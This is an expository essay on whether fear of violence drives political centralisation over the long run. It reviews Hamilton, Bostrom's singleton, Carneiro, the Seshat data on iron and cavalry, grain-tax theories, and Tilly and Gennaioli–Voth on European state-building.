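# Do security demands centralise norms and regulation over the long run?

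## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Historians, political scientists and philosophers have long debated the claim that people and governments who fear violence or catastrophe accept larger political units, more uniform rules and less room for dissent, and that over centuries this could lead to some form of world authority. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that a quarrel between two rulers of equal rank needs a judge with wider jurisdiction, and that peace therefore requires one monarch over all of humankind (*World Government*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). Modern advocates of world government generally prefer a federation to a monarch, but preventing war is still a large part of their case.

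Security demand is the wish for protection against violence or catastrophe, together with a willingness to give up money or freedom for it. A polity is any politically organised society, from a chiefdom of a few villages to an empire. According to Our World in Data's *Sovereign state*, Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, two political scientists who compile a register of past states, count a polity as a sovereign state only if it has a population of at least 10,000, internal control over much of its territory, control of its foreign relations and recognition by other states.

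Scholars of international relations say that sovereign states exist under anarchy, which Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, define as the lack of a supreme authority with coercive powers to resolve disputes or enforce law. Anarchy in this sense does not imply disorder, since states under it still sign treaties and deliver one another's post.

State capacity is a government's ability to tax, administer and enforce its rules across its territory, and it can be low in a state that looks large on a map. In *Before Colonization* (2025), a book on non-Western states in the nineteenth century, Butcher and Griffiths distinguish "billiard balls", centralised states with clear borders, from "bull's-eyes", whose authority fades with distance from the capital and may overlap with a neighbour's. Most nineteenth-century states outside Europe and East Asia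 were bull's-eyes, according to a review of the book in the *Asian Review of Books*.

### The causal chain

Alexander Hamilton gave an early and unusually complete statement of the argument in *The Federalist 8* (1787), a newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the proposed United States Constitution. He argued that if the American states separated, they would fight. The weaker states would raise standing armies first, to make up for their smaller populations, and would strengthen their executives to run those armies. This would give them an advantage over bigger neighbours, which would then have to do the same for their pride and safety, until the whole continent had military establishments like Europe's. Under constant alarm, he wrote, even a people attached to liberty becomes "willing to run the risk of being less free".

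Hamilton's remedy also centralised power. He argued that a single union would give Americans something like the insulation of an island, which would let them keep a small army and a limited executive. On his account, insecurity concentrates power either in each separate state or in a government above them.

In general form the argument has four links:

1. A threat raises the demand for protection.
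2. Protection works better on a larger scale, or under rules that bind everyone alike.
3. For that reason authority moves upward, or norms become stricter and more uniform.
4. The change outlasts the threat.

Any of these can fail. A real threat may create little demand for a higher authority if existing institutions protect people from most of the harm. Thomas Hobbes thought this was true of relations between states. He argued that individuals without a government live in misery and so have strong reason to submit to one. But states at odds with each other still protect their subjects' livelihoods, so people have much less reason to want a world sovereign, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view.

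Larger scale does not always protect better, either. Gennaioli and Voth, in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, model the growth of European states and test the model against data from 374 battles. They find that an external threat stifles state-building when money does not decide who wins wars. When money does decide, internally cohesive states invest in their capacity to tax while divided states give up the competition, so the same threat makes states diverge. Butcher (2025), in *Before Colonization*, a short essay on the book of that name, reports that war and trade in nineteenth-century West Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia sometimes led to limited centralisation but more often to fragmentation. He and Griffiths attribute this to the difficulty of moving people, goods and ideas, which made central rule expensive.

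States could also fail to create a common authority even if all of them would gain from it. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form a permanent federation, with a congress to judge their disputes and joint armies to act against any member that defied it. Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational but did not expect it to be adopted. He argued that sovereigns would not join voluntarily, so only a revolution could bring the federation about, and that a revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. States can also get some of the benefits of scale from an alliance while keeping their own armies and laws.

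Finally, authority gained in an emergency may lapse. Governments that ration food in wartime usually stop when food is plentiful again. Empires can also break up. According to the Asian Review of Books, the number of states in South Asia rose sharply in the eighteenth century as the Mughal Empire pulled back. For a claim about the long run, persistence probably matters more than any other step in the chain. Even occasional centralisation will add up over a thousand years if it usually outlasts the threat that caused it, but frequent danger will produce no trend if the centralisation usually fades.

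### Centralisation, convergence and conformity pressure

The phrase "centralised norms and regulation" can refer to three outcomes, and arguments often switch between them. These outcomes can occur together, but each also occurs alone.

Centralisation means moving the power to make and enforce rules to fewer or higher authorities. In Butcher's definition, centralisation within a state happens when rulers take away local actors' autonomy to decide their own laws, levy their own taxes and keep their own militaries. Suppose a transport ministry takes over setting bus fares from town councils and sets a different fare in every town. The power has moved, but fares are no more alike than before and passengers face no new social disapproval.

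Convergence means that rules or norms in different places become more alike, with or without a common authority. For example, public libraries in unconnected towns may each drop their fines for late books after finding that the fines cost more to collect than they bring in. Their rules then match, though no one ordered the change and no one would punish a library that kept its fines. Convergence also differs from diffusion, in which a policy spreads because governments respond to one another's choices. Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion* points out that diffusion can make policies more similar but need not, and the library example shows that policies can also become similar without diffusion.

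Conformity pressure is the social or legal punishment of people who depart from shared norms. In one village, neighbours stop greeting a family that mows its lawn on Sundays. In the next, nobody minds Sunday mowing, but people gossip about anyone who skips the summer fair. Conformity pressure is strong in both villages, yet no authority has gained power and their norms have not become more alike.

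A finding about one of these outcomes therefore cannot substitute for a finding about another. The American states Hamilton imagined become more alike as they copy each other's armies and executives, and power centralises within each of them, but there is still anarchy between them. Fear could likewise make a world of rival states more uniform without making it more united.

### Bostrom's singleton and the long-run trend

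Nick Bostrom's short note *What is a Singleton?* (2005) is the most compact statement of the long-run claim. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The idea is much broader than that of a world state, a global body with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. A world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to stop would all count. A singleton could also exist without a central institution. The world's advanced cultures might all come to hold the same basic values, which would be convergence taken to its limit, or a single moral code might spread everywhere through conformity pressure, because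 its followers gave each other preferential treatment.

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it is more likely true than not. As historical evidence, he cites the progression from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's multinational organisations, regional alliances and structures of international governance. If that trend continued, it would end in one unit. Security is only one of the forces he mentions. One agency might gain a decisive technological lead and keep everyone else from catching up. Support for a singleton might also grow gradually as people came to care more about problems that separate states cannot solve, such as arms races. A war with weapons of mass destruction could hasten the change, and he notes that the League of Nations and the United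 Nations both grew out of world wars. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a singleton to form and might then make it permanent, while wide use of cryptography would hinder the kinds that rely on strong central control. His later vulnerable world hypothesis, on which some technologies could devastate civilisation unless governance becomes far stronger, gives security a larger role.

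The early part of the sequence is well supported as a description. Carneiro's *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) dates the first merging of autonomous villages into larger units to perhaps 5000 B.C. and the first state to around 4000 B.C. In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Carol Ember and her co-authors coded 289 archaeological traditions and found that political integration rose over 12,000 years along a quadratic curve. They extrapolated the curve to a world state but acknowledged potential problems with the analysis's method and theory.

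*How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) uses a different measure, the "effective number" of states, which political scientists usually apply to parties. It is 1 divided by the sum of the states' squared shares of the world's land or population. If one state held 90 per cent of the world's land and ten others held 1 per cent each, the plain count would be eleven and the effective number about 1.2. The effective number has fallen exponentially over 5,000 years. If the trend continued, it would reach a single state around the year 3700 by area and around 5000 by population, with a combined estimate of 4600. Taagepera and Nemčok warn that projections are not predictions, and the 1,300-year gap between the area and population estimates supports their caution. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, who bases his argument on weapons and the struggle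 for recognition, guesses that a world state will arrive within about 200 years.

The rise in political complexity and polity size has also been far from steady. In *Rise and fall of political complexity in island South-East Asia*, Currie, Greenhill and colleagues compared six models of political evolution in Austronesian-speaking societies. They used phylogenetic methods, which reconstruct the past of related groups from a family tree, in this case a tree of their languages. In the best-fitting model, complexity both rises and falls in small steps. A model that fits almost as well also allows sudden large falls. Large upward jumps did not occur. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* reports a similar pattern for polity size, with repeated cycles and an occasional upward sweep.

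Whether the number of states has risen or fallen over the last two centuries depends on how they are counted. The widely used Correlates of War register has 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas, because its main criterion was that both France and Britain keep a diplomat of a certain rank there. The register that Butcher and Griffiths describe in *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020) has about 219. Since there are between 193 and 196 today, the number has either grown more than eightfold or fallen slightly. Butcher and Griffiths identify 482 sovereign states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2016. Hundreds of them had gone by the early twentieth century, and Griffiths (2025), in *Colonization*, attributes what may be the largest state extinction in history to European colonialism. Rivalry among the colonisers may have played a part, but the inhabitants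 of the conquered states mostly had not asked for protection on a larger scale. A fall in the number of polities is therefore weak evidence of security demand unless we know who wanted the merger.

The sequence shows that political units can grow by many orders of magnitude, and that they seem to do so one level at a time, but it does not explain why they grew. The last step, from states to the United Nations, also differs from the earlier ones. Local leaders lost their armed forces and their control of taxes when chiefdoms became states, but the United Nations has taken neither from its members, so by Butcher's definition there has been little centralisation at that level. Every earlier merger also took place among rivals, whose presence gave people a reason to combine. A polity that covered the Earth would have no outside enemy, so something other than fear of neighbours would have to hold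 it together.

### Three tests

If security demands cause centralisation, centralisation should come after threats. The League of Nations and the United Nations fit this pattern, since each was founded after a world war. But some threat precedes almost any reform, so the test is informative only if it also counts the threats after which nothing changed. The order of events can also mislead. People may centralise authority because they foresee a danger, as Hamilton hoped New Yorkers would, in which case the new authority comes before any violence. And a ruler with a strong central state is better placed to choose war, so a war may result from centralisation.

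Centralisation should also be stronger where threats are stronger. Hamilton argued that Britain, an island with a powerful navy, needed only a small army at home and so kept its liberties. On the continent, he thought, it would have needed an army as large as those of the other great powers and would in all probability have ended under the absolute power of one man. This comparison is the right sort of evidence, but it is a single case, Hamilton was campaigning when he made it, and an island differs from its neighbours in more than its exposure to invasion. Butcher reports that war in Africa and Asia more often went with fragmentation, which is a serious difficulty for this prediction.

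The hardest requirement is to show that trade, imitation or cheaper communication does not explain the same facts equally well. Theorists of very different schools expect some kind of world governance. Jebari and Adler compare the routes they propose, which include fear of destructive weapons, the desire of peoples for recognition, and the slow growth of commerce and institutions. Since all of these lead to a similar outcome, the outcome alone would not show which one caused it. Spruyt, in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, argues that any causal account of the state has to deal with warfare, trade and finance, and the ideas that make rule legitimate. Security therefore has to explain something that the other causes leave unexplained, though it need not explain everything.

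The three rival explanations, trade, imitation and communication, are each hard to assess. Trade can pay for a central government, but it can also pay for secession. The Asian Review of Books quotes an example from Butcher and Griffiths, in which pepper revenues in northern Sumatra supported dozens of semi-autonomous "pepper-rajas" and broke up the Sultanate of Aceh. With imitation, one has to find out whether a government copied its neighbour's institutions for fear of defeat or because they looked convenient. Communication is the most difficult of the three. Butcher and Griffiths tested war, trade and "interaction capacity" (roughly, transport and communications) against each other, and they favour interaction capacity as the explanation of direct central rule. Yet good roads may also allow a threatened government to centralise, which would make them a condition for the security mechanism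 as well as a competitor to it. The informative cases are those in which danger varies independently of communication. If safe, well-connected places centralise while endangered, badly connected ones do not, communication explains most of the pattern. Security also contributes if, among places with equally good roads, the endangered ones centralise further.

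## War and the growth of larger polities

War can enlarge polities even when nobody wants or plans it. When neighbouring polities of different size and organisation fight, the larger or better organised side wins more often. It absorbs the losers, destroys them or drives them away, and those that survive a defeat copy the features that beat them. After many wars, small and badly organised polities become rare and the average polity is larger. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, calls this cultural multilevel selection and defends it in his book *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025). According to the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where he works, the theory holds that competition between societies pushed them to grow and develop more sophisticated institutions, with oppression and inequality among the results.

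Average polity size rises only if conquests last. If sixteen villages of 100 people fight in pairs and each winner absorbs the loser, the average polity doubles to 200 people. If half of the eight unions then break up into their original villages, there are twelve polities and the average falls to 133. The theory therefore has to explain why larger polities hold together as well as why they win.

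Copying weapons matters as much as conquest. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues argue in *Rise of the war machines* (2021) that once a weapon had proved effective, nearby societies had to adopt it or risk their survival. Horse archery spread this way from the nomads of the Eurasian steppe to neighbouring farming societies, and societies facing better bows made better armour.

Only part of this process involves demand for security. Some people join a league for protection from raiders, but others are absorbed without seeking protection, as when a king annexes their land for its tribute.

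### Nowhere to flee

In his 1970 article on the origin of the state, Robert Carneiro observed that war occurs almost everywhere but states arose independently in only a few places, so war alone cannot explain them. He argued that the losers also had to be unable to leave. In the Amazon basin, farmland was plentiful and a beaten village could move away and clear new fields, so fighting scattered people rather than uniting them. The valleys of coastal Peru were strips of farmland enclosed by desert, mountains and sea. Once they had filled up, a defeated village could only submit and pay tribute. Winning villages grew into chiefdoms, which fought each other until one ruled a whole valley and eventually several.

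Carneiro called this circumscription. He allowed that unusually rich land could have the same effect as a desert, because people may submit rather than leave it, and that close-packed neighbours can block an escape as effectively as mountains.

Hawaii suggests that circumscription is not enough either. Before 1778 four or more chiefdoms ruled the islands, and the Big Island alternated between one ruler and several. Its people had few places to flee to, yet unification did not last. Soon after Western arms arrived, Kamehameha I used them to unite the whole archipelago. A lasting military advantage seems to have made this unification possible.

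### The Seshat tests

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) is the most ambitious statistical test of these ideas so far, and uses Hawaii as one of its illustrative cases. Its data come from Seshat, a databank of coded facts about past societies. The sample covers 373 societies from 35 areas in ten world regions, from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. In each region, the researchers chose at least one area where complex societies arose early, one where they arose late and one in between. For each area, they recorded which polity held it at every century mark.

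They measured complexity in three ways. "Scale" combines a polity's population, its territory and the population of its largest settlement logarithmically, so that 3 corresponds to about 1,000 people and 6 to about a million. "Hierarchy" is the average number of levels in the army, the administration and the settlement pattern. "Governance" counts how many of eleven features a polity had, including full-time bureaucrats, professional soldiers, a formal legal code and courts.

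Against these outcomes they set 17 predictors, each standing for a theory:

| Type of theory | Predictors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Yield per hectare; time since farming began | Positive for all three outcomes, though the effect of time on governance is not significant |
| Public goods and the economy | Infrastructure; irrigation; largest settlement; markets; money; writing and records | No significant effect |
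| Size | Population; territory | No significant effect |
| Internal conflict | Social classes; levels of hierarchy; cereal crops | No significant effect |
| Religion | Belief in moralising supernatural punishment; human sacrifice | No significant effect |
| War between polities | Range of military technology; iron and cavalry | Positive for all three outcomes, though the effect of military technology on scale is not significant |

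The study tested all 131,072 possible combinations of 17 predictors. Each regression explained a polity's complexity by its complexity in earlier centuries and the predictors' values a century before. The study also checked for the influence of nearby areas and areas with related languages. It ranked the models by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms. A gap of more than 10 points leaves the worse model with essentially no support. The best models that combined agriculture with public goods and economic functions, but without war, trailed by 23 to 63 points.

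The strongest predictor for all three outcomes was the joint spread of iron and cavalry. The published equation for scale shows how large the effect is:

Scale next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × Scale − 0.04 × Scale² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry + random error

Yield is in tons per hectare. The last predictor is 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry and 2 for one with both. Because the scale is logarithmic, acquiring both multiplies a polity's expected size a century later by about 2.1. An extra ton of grain or roots per hectare multiplies it by about 1.26.

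The squared term makes growth level off. For a region with a yield of one ton per hectare and 4,000 years of farming, the equation predicts that polity size will level off at roughly 50,000 people without iron and cavalry. With both, it levels off at a little over a million, and after four centuries the polity has covered about two thirds of the distance to that size on a logarithmic scale. Because the published coefficients are rounded, these figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

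The best models account for 89 to 92 per cent of the variation in complexity, largely because a large polity in one century is usually still large in the next. Without the terms for past complexity, the models account for 58 to 71 per cent. Turchin and colleagues also fitted the equations to nine world regions at a time and predicted the tenth, and the predictions were almost as accurate. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from one well-documented part of the world.

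### Does the result show that war was the cause?

The timing supports the view that military technology contributed to social complexity. Complexity follows weapons by a century or more, and stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented cavalry, which then spread across Afro-Eurasia. The 2021 study of weapons found that a polity's population, territory and governance played no major role in the evolution of its military technology. This makes it less likely that big states simply acquired more weapons, and it is much better evidence than a correlation at a single date. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* that productive farming, large groups, towns, hierarchy and inequality often occur together, so a snapshot can make almost any of them look like the cause of the others.

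The predictors measure military technology, which is only indirect evidence of war. The index adds up 46 items, such as types of armour, projectiles and fortifications, on the reasoning that people invest in expensive defences when their neighbours threaten them. The Seshat researchers also tried to code the harm done by war directly, with 17 indicators, but found too little information to use them in the main analysis. The two measures correlate at more than 0.9 for well-documented polities, but it is uncertain whether they agree as closely for the others.

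Iron and horses did more than intensify war. Iron tools raised harvests, and horses carried messages, officials and supplies as well as archers, so their effect on polity size may partly be an effect of transport. Turchin and his co-authors give this reading some support. They attribute the small territory of the Aztec Empire, under 30,000 square kilometres, to the need to move troops and food on foot, and they doubt that it is a coincidence that the Incas, who built the only very large empire in the Americas before Columbus, had llamas. The index of military technology has a similar problem, because a region's closeness to the main trade routes of Eurasia helps to predict its weapons. Horses make both conquest and government at a distance easier, and the regression cannot separate the two effects. Butcher and Griffiths's rival explanation, that transport and communications determine how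 far a centre can rule, therefore remains open.

The 373 societies may also amount to fewer independent cases. Iron and cavalry spread through the same places at nearly the same time, so the regressions could not separate their effects. Any uncoded factor that spread with them would look equally powerful. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge this hidden-variable problem and call their causal interpretation provisional. They also did not test Carneiro's condition, since none of the 17 predictors records whether the defeated could leave.

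Missing data are a particular worry with Seshat because they have already undone one prominent result. In 2019 a team that included several of the databank's architects reported in *Nature* that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. Beheim, Shariff and colleagues (2019) objected to the paper's analysis methods, treatment of missing data and quality of sources. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) recount in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the team had recoded them as evidence of absence. When the critics used only observed data, the result reversed, and *Nature* published a retraction in 2021.

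The 2022 analysis handles most gaps better. It leaves the complexity measures as they are and fills in missing predictors statistically 20 times, with a random element so that the results reflect the uncertainty. However, the coders enter a weapon as absent if there is no evidence that a society used it, which resembles the old mistake. Small societies without writing tend to leave less evidence, so this rule could make them look less well armed than they were and strengthen the link between weapons and size. It probably affects the variable for iron and cavalry less, since that variable comes from separate maps of when each technology spread.

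Published exchanges between the Seshat team and its critics have left much unsettled. In *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*, Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020) responded to complaints about the roles of research assistants and experts in preparing the data for the 2019 paper, and about how it divided history into periods. In *Coding culture*, Slingerland, Atkinson and colleagues (2020) argue that such databases need agreed standards because cultural data pose distinct problems. An earlier dispute concerned a 2013 model by Turchin and three colleagues that also gave a central role to war and horses. In a letter to the journal, a critic questioned whether the spread of horse-related weapons explained the pattern of complex societies between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The modellers replied, but in a blog post, *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?*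 (2014), the critic complained that they had misunderstood the objections, and blamed much of this on the journal's 500-word limit.

Criticism has also come from researchers close to the project. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos list three respondents to a 2026 symposium on Turchin's book, in the journal *Cliodynamics*, among those who doubt that patterns across a sample support his causal conclusions. Two of the three, the archaeologist Gary Feinman and the anthropologist Nikolay Kradin, co-authored the 2022 paper. The review by Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos also found that Turchin was an author of about 35 per cent of the field's indexed works and that 30 per cent engaged with Seshat, so confirmation from independent researchers and independent data would be very valuable.

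Even a sound result would cover only part of the claim that security centralises norms and rules. Scale measures how big a polity is. Hierarchy counts levels of command, and an empire that rules through vassal kings can have many levels while leaving each kingdom its own laws. Governance comes closest, because it includes a legal code and courts, but a polity scores for having a code even if half its villages ignore it. None of these variables measures convergence of norms or pressure to conform. Historians studying how war made rules more uniform within states have focused mainly on Europe, and Charles Tilly's account is the best known.

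### Grain, taxes and writing

The main recent rival to the war explanation is that states formed where rulers could easily take food as tax. The political scientist James Scott made this view popular. Cereals grow above ground in fixed fields, ripen at a predictable time and store well, so an official can see the crop, arrive at harvest and take a share. Roots and tubers are harder to tax because farmers can leave them in the ground until they need them.

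In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) tested this on 868 cultures. They placed the cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated how often each trait appeared or disappeared along the branches when another trait was present and when it was absent. They counted a society as a state if it had at least three levels of authority above the local community. Atkinson was also one of the critics of the 2019 Seshat paper.

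In the model, societies that grew mainly grain became states at a low rate, while the rate for other societies was zero. Intensive farming (irrigation or shorter fallow periods) looked more like a consequence of the state than a cause. It raised the rate at which states formed from 0.03 to 0.06, but having a state raised the rate at which societies took up intensive farming from 0.05 to 0.31. Taxation appeared only where people grew grain, and writing only where people paid taxes, which fits the idea that officials adopted writing to keep tax records.

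Some of these findings are fragile. Only 83 societies had data on taxation, and the evidence linking taxation to grain became weak in one check. Fourteen of the 90 states with crop data did not rely on grain, and most of those were in tropical Africa. Because the model's rate of state formation without grain is zero, it can account for these states only as grain-growing states that later changed crops, which seems unlikely for so many root-growing societies in one region. When Opie and Atkinson looked at the 241 societies of the Atlantic–Congo language family alone, they found no link between grain and states. They suggest that local environments explain the difference.

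The two studies disagree about grain but not about war, which the 2025 study did not test. The Seshat team included cereal crops among its 17 predictors and found no support for them. However, its regressions tested grain alongside war and crop yields, while Opie and Atkinson examined traits in pairs. If grain-growing societies also fought more, some of war's effect would appear as an effect of grain in the paired analysis. The studies also measure different outcomes. A small kingdom can reach the threshold of three levels of authority, whereas the effects of iron and cavalry are clearest in the rise of very large empires. Taxable crops could help explain why a state formed at all, while war could help explain how large it became.

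The studies also disagree about farming. The Seshat team found that high yields led to complexity, with only a weak effect in the other direction, while Opie and Atkinson found that the stronger effect ran from states to intensive farming. Both findings could be right because yield and intensity differ, and good soil can give a high yield without irrigation.

If the tax explanation is correct, the growth of early states is weaker evidence of a demand for security, since rulers may have taken grain simply because they could. But the two motives are hard to separate, because full granaries attract raiders as well as tax collectors, and farmers with stored grain have more reason to pay a protector.

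### Empire sizes and the road to a single polity

*Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) reports that the population of the largest polity has grown by seven orders of magnitude in 12,000 years, from hundreds of people to more than a billion. The growth came in bursts. The first states to control more than 100,000 square kilometres, Akkad in Mesopotamia and Old Kingdom Egypt, appeared after bronze weapons began to spread around 3000 BCE. New Kingdom Egypt passed a million square kilometres after war chariots were introduced. The chariot empires collapsed at the end of the Bronze Age, and the maximum territory of a state fell. It rose again after the introduction of cavalry, to above 3 million square kilometres, with very large empires arising three or four centuries after cavalry reached each major region of Eurasia. Turchin and colleagues report that the maximum then fluctuated around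 that level for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder and the European colonial empires.

The plateau of 3 million square kilometres is better read as a typical size for leading empires than as a ceiling, because some empires grew far larger. In Taagepera's measurements, the Mongol Empire covered about 24 million square kilometres in the late thirteenth century, when it was already dividing into separate khanates. The British Empire reached about 35 million around 1920, roughly a quarter of the world's land, and lost most of it within fifty years.

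The link between each burst of growth and a new weapon is plausible but easy to overstate. People improved their weapons often, so a historian can usually find an innovation some centuries before any large empire. The strongest evidence is the regular delay between the arrival of cavalry and the rise of large empires, because horses reached different regions at different times.

Carneiro also extrapolated the long trend toward fewer polities. In 1978 he estimated that there were several hundred thousand autonomous political units around 1000 BCE and projected that there would be a single world polity by about AD 2300, some 1,400 years before the earliest of Taagepera and Nemčok's dates.

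The dates differ mainly because the scholars counted polities differently. Carneiro gave a village the same weight as an empire, so his total fell steeply as states absorbed the last independent villages. Taagepera and Nemčok's effective number depends mostly on the largest states, so it barely changes when a state absorbs a village.

Carneiro's date for a single world state also depends on the decline in the number of polities having accelerated. If the number had fallen at a constant percentage rate from 1000 BCE to today's roughly 200 states, it would take about another 2,000 years to reach one. The decline did accelerate while colonial empires were absorbing independent peoples, but the number of states has risen since 1945.

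In the Seshat equation, a polity with a given agricultural yield and weaponry grows towards a fixed size and then fluctuates around it, apart from a slow upward drift as its history of farming lengthens. The equation therefore does not support a steady trend towards a single world polity. Another large jump in size requires another change on the scale of cavalry or gunpowder, and past polity sizes can't be used to predict when that might happen.

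## War preparation and uniform rule inside states

The sociologist Charles Tilly traced the modern European state to the problem of paying for war. A ruler who wanted an army needed men, food and cash. He could plunder a province once, but to fight year after year he had to know who lived there and what they owned, so he appointed assessors, collectors and clerks. Their offices and registers remained when the fighting stopped, and he could use them to govern in peacetime, though Tilly thought rulers had rarely planned this.

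Local differences in measures, institutions and language made it harder for these officials to raise taxes and troops. If a bushel in one town held more than a bushel in the next, the treasury could not tell which town was paying its share of a grain tax. A province with its own assembly could refuse the tax altogether, and a recruit who did not understand the language of command was of little use. After Prussia seized Silesia from Austria in 1740, it suppressed the regional assembly and replaced private tax contractors with salaried officials. According to Gennaioli and Voth, annual revenue more than doubled.

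Rulers often stopped making rules uniform once they could raise the revenue they needed. The union of England and Scotland in 1707, during a long war with France, gave the two countries common taxes, coinage and measures, but Scotland kept its own private law, courts and established church.

Uniformity also had causes other than war. In 1790, two years before it went to war with its neighbours, France divided itself into departments with identical administrations and began work on a common system of measures. Many of the petitions that French villages drew up in 1789 asked for uniform measures, because lords used oversized ones to collect more grain.

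It is also unclear how much of this growth reflects a demand for security. Tilly (1982), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared states to protection rackets. A racketeer charges people for protection from a danger he created himself, and Tilly argued that kings did much the same when they taxed their subjects for wars they had chosen to start. Besley and Persson (2009), in *The Origins of State Capacity*, instead treat fighting an external war as a benefit that the whole country shares, which gives it a common interest in a stronger tax system. Gennaioli and Voth side with Tilly on this point for the period from 1600 to 1800, when they think most wars served princes seeking glory and power.

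### When money decides wars

Medieval Europe also had frequent wars, but they did not produce strong central states. Gennaioli and Voth argue that this was because money did not yet determine who won. Cannon then made old city walls useless, and fortifications that could withstand cannon fire were very expensive. Soldiers with firearms needed constant drill, so rulers began to keep standing armies. Military costs regularly made up 80 per cent or more of government spending.

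The model has two rulers, each with a country of many districts. In a district the ruler has not centralised, a local lord sets the taxes and keeps the proceeds. Goods that cross a district border are taxed twice, so people trade less. A ruler who takes over a district gains its taxes and increases its trade, but he must first buy off or defeat the lord. He begins with the lords who resist least, so each further district costs more. Raising revenue R costs him c × R², where c is higher in a more divided country. In peace he collects R in each of two periods, and his best choice is R = 1/c.

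War breaks out with probability θ. It consumes both rulers' revenue in the first period, and the winner takes both countries' revenue in the second. If the armies are of equal size, the home ruler's chance of winning is:

Home revenue^λ ÷ (Home revenue^λ + Foreign revenue^λ)

The exponent λ measures how much money matters. A ruler with twice his rival's revenue wins half the time if λ is 0, two thirds of the time if it is 1, and eight times in nine if it is 3. When the two countries are equally cohesive, each ruler raises:

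R = (1/c) × [1 + (θ/4)(λ − 3)]

If war is certain and λ is 1, the ruler raises half the revenue he would raise in peace, because he will spend his first year's taxes on the war, he may lose the rest, and extra money barely improves his odds of winning. The threat of war increases revenue only if λ is above 3.

For values of λ above 1, the model may have several equilibria or none, so Gennaioli and Voth use a simpler formula for the odds when they compare unequal countries. Each country then has its own threshold, which is higher for a divided country. As money becomes more important, at some stage the ruler of a cohesive country centralises more than he would in peace, while the ruler of a divided one centralises less. If the divided country also fights less effectively, its revenue can fall as money matters more. The importance of money also affects who attacks. When money matters little,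 the poorer ruler has more to gain from a war, so wars tend to break up large holdings. When it matters a great deal, the richer ruler attacks and strong states absorb weak ones.

### Battles and tax records

European tax records show a growing gap between states. In England, average annual tax per person rose from the equivalent of 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages around 1500 to 15.5 days by about 1780, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 days to 1.5. Poland's total revenue fell from half of England's to 5 per cent of it, and its neighbours then partitioned it until no Polish state remained.

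Gennaioli and Voth used 374 battles fought between 1500 and 1800 to test whether money became more important for winning. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and a bigger advantage in revenue did not help. After 1650, the richer side was up to three times as likely to win as the poorer side. Their regressions are less convincing than this comparison. They cover only the 257 battles with the necessary data, 38 of them from before 1650. The estimated effect of revenue is larger in the later period (0.62 against 0.45), but the difference is well within the margin of error.

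They then compared cohesive and fragmented states, measuring cohesion by the number of earlier states on the same territory, its area and its ethnic diversity. After 1650, fragmented states had a 33 per cent chance of a fall in tax pressure from one half-century to the next, against 12.5 per cent for cohesive ones. Frequent wars among a country's neighbours were associated with weak revenue growth in both groups before 1650, but only in fragmented states afterwards. This fits the model well, and a simple theory that war builds states would not predict it. However, the regressions contain only 53 observations, 19 of them from fragmented states, so a few countries could explain the pattern.

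Strong states may choose to fight more, so Gennaioli and Voth also used wars among a country's neighbours to predict its own wars. With this method, the estimated effect of war on taxes tripled. But neighbours' wars only weakly predicted a country's own wars in that sample, and they could affect revenue in other ways, such as by disrupting trade. Gennaioli and Voth claim only that the correlations are consistent with their theory.

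The model also helps explain why rules varied so much within some very large empires. The Ottomans usually kept the tax system of each territory they conquered. Roman provinces and cities had their own dues, and Ming China left assessment and collection to lower levels of government. Iron and cavalry, the best predictors of polity size in the Seshat data, could evidently enlarge an empire without making its rules uniform.

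### The survival of small states

In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), Scott Abramson mapped every European state from 1100 to 1790 and found that most small states had not disappeared, though one would expect them to have done so if weak states dropped out of the competition. He counted a territory as a state if no foreign army occupied it, it could tax, and it did not share a ruler with another territory.

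The average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states account for the increase. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, slightly less than the area of Malta. Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already survived for a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. This pattern did not change when war became more expensive.

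Abramson agrees that money won wars but argues that small states often had more of it. In the fifteenth century Venice's revenue was 60 per cent greater than France's, and a rich town could hire an army for a season. He attributes the political map of Europe mainly to the revival of trade. Between the Low Countries and northern Italy, where towns were close together, the number of states kept rising. Elsewhere it began to fall in the early fifteenth century. Since political fragmentation might itself encourage towns, he isolated the effect of urban growth by using chance variations in how well the climate suited cereals. He found that towns led to small independent states.

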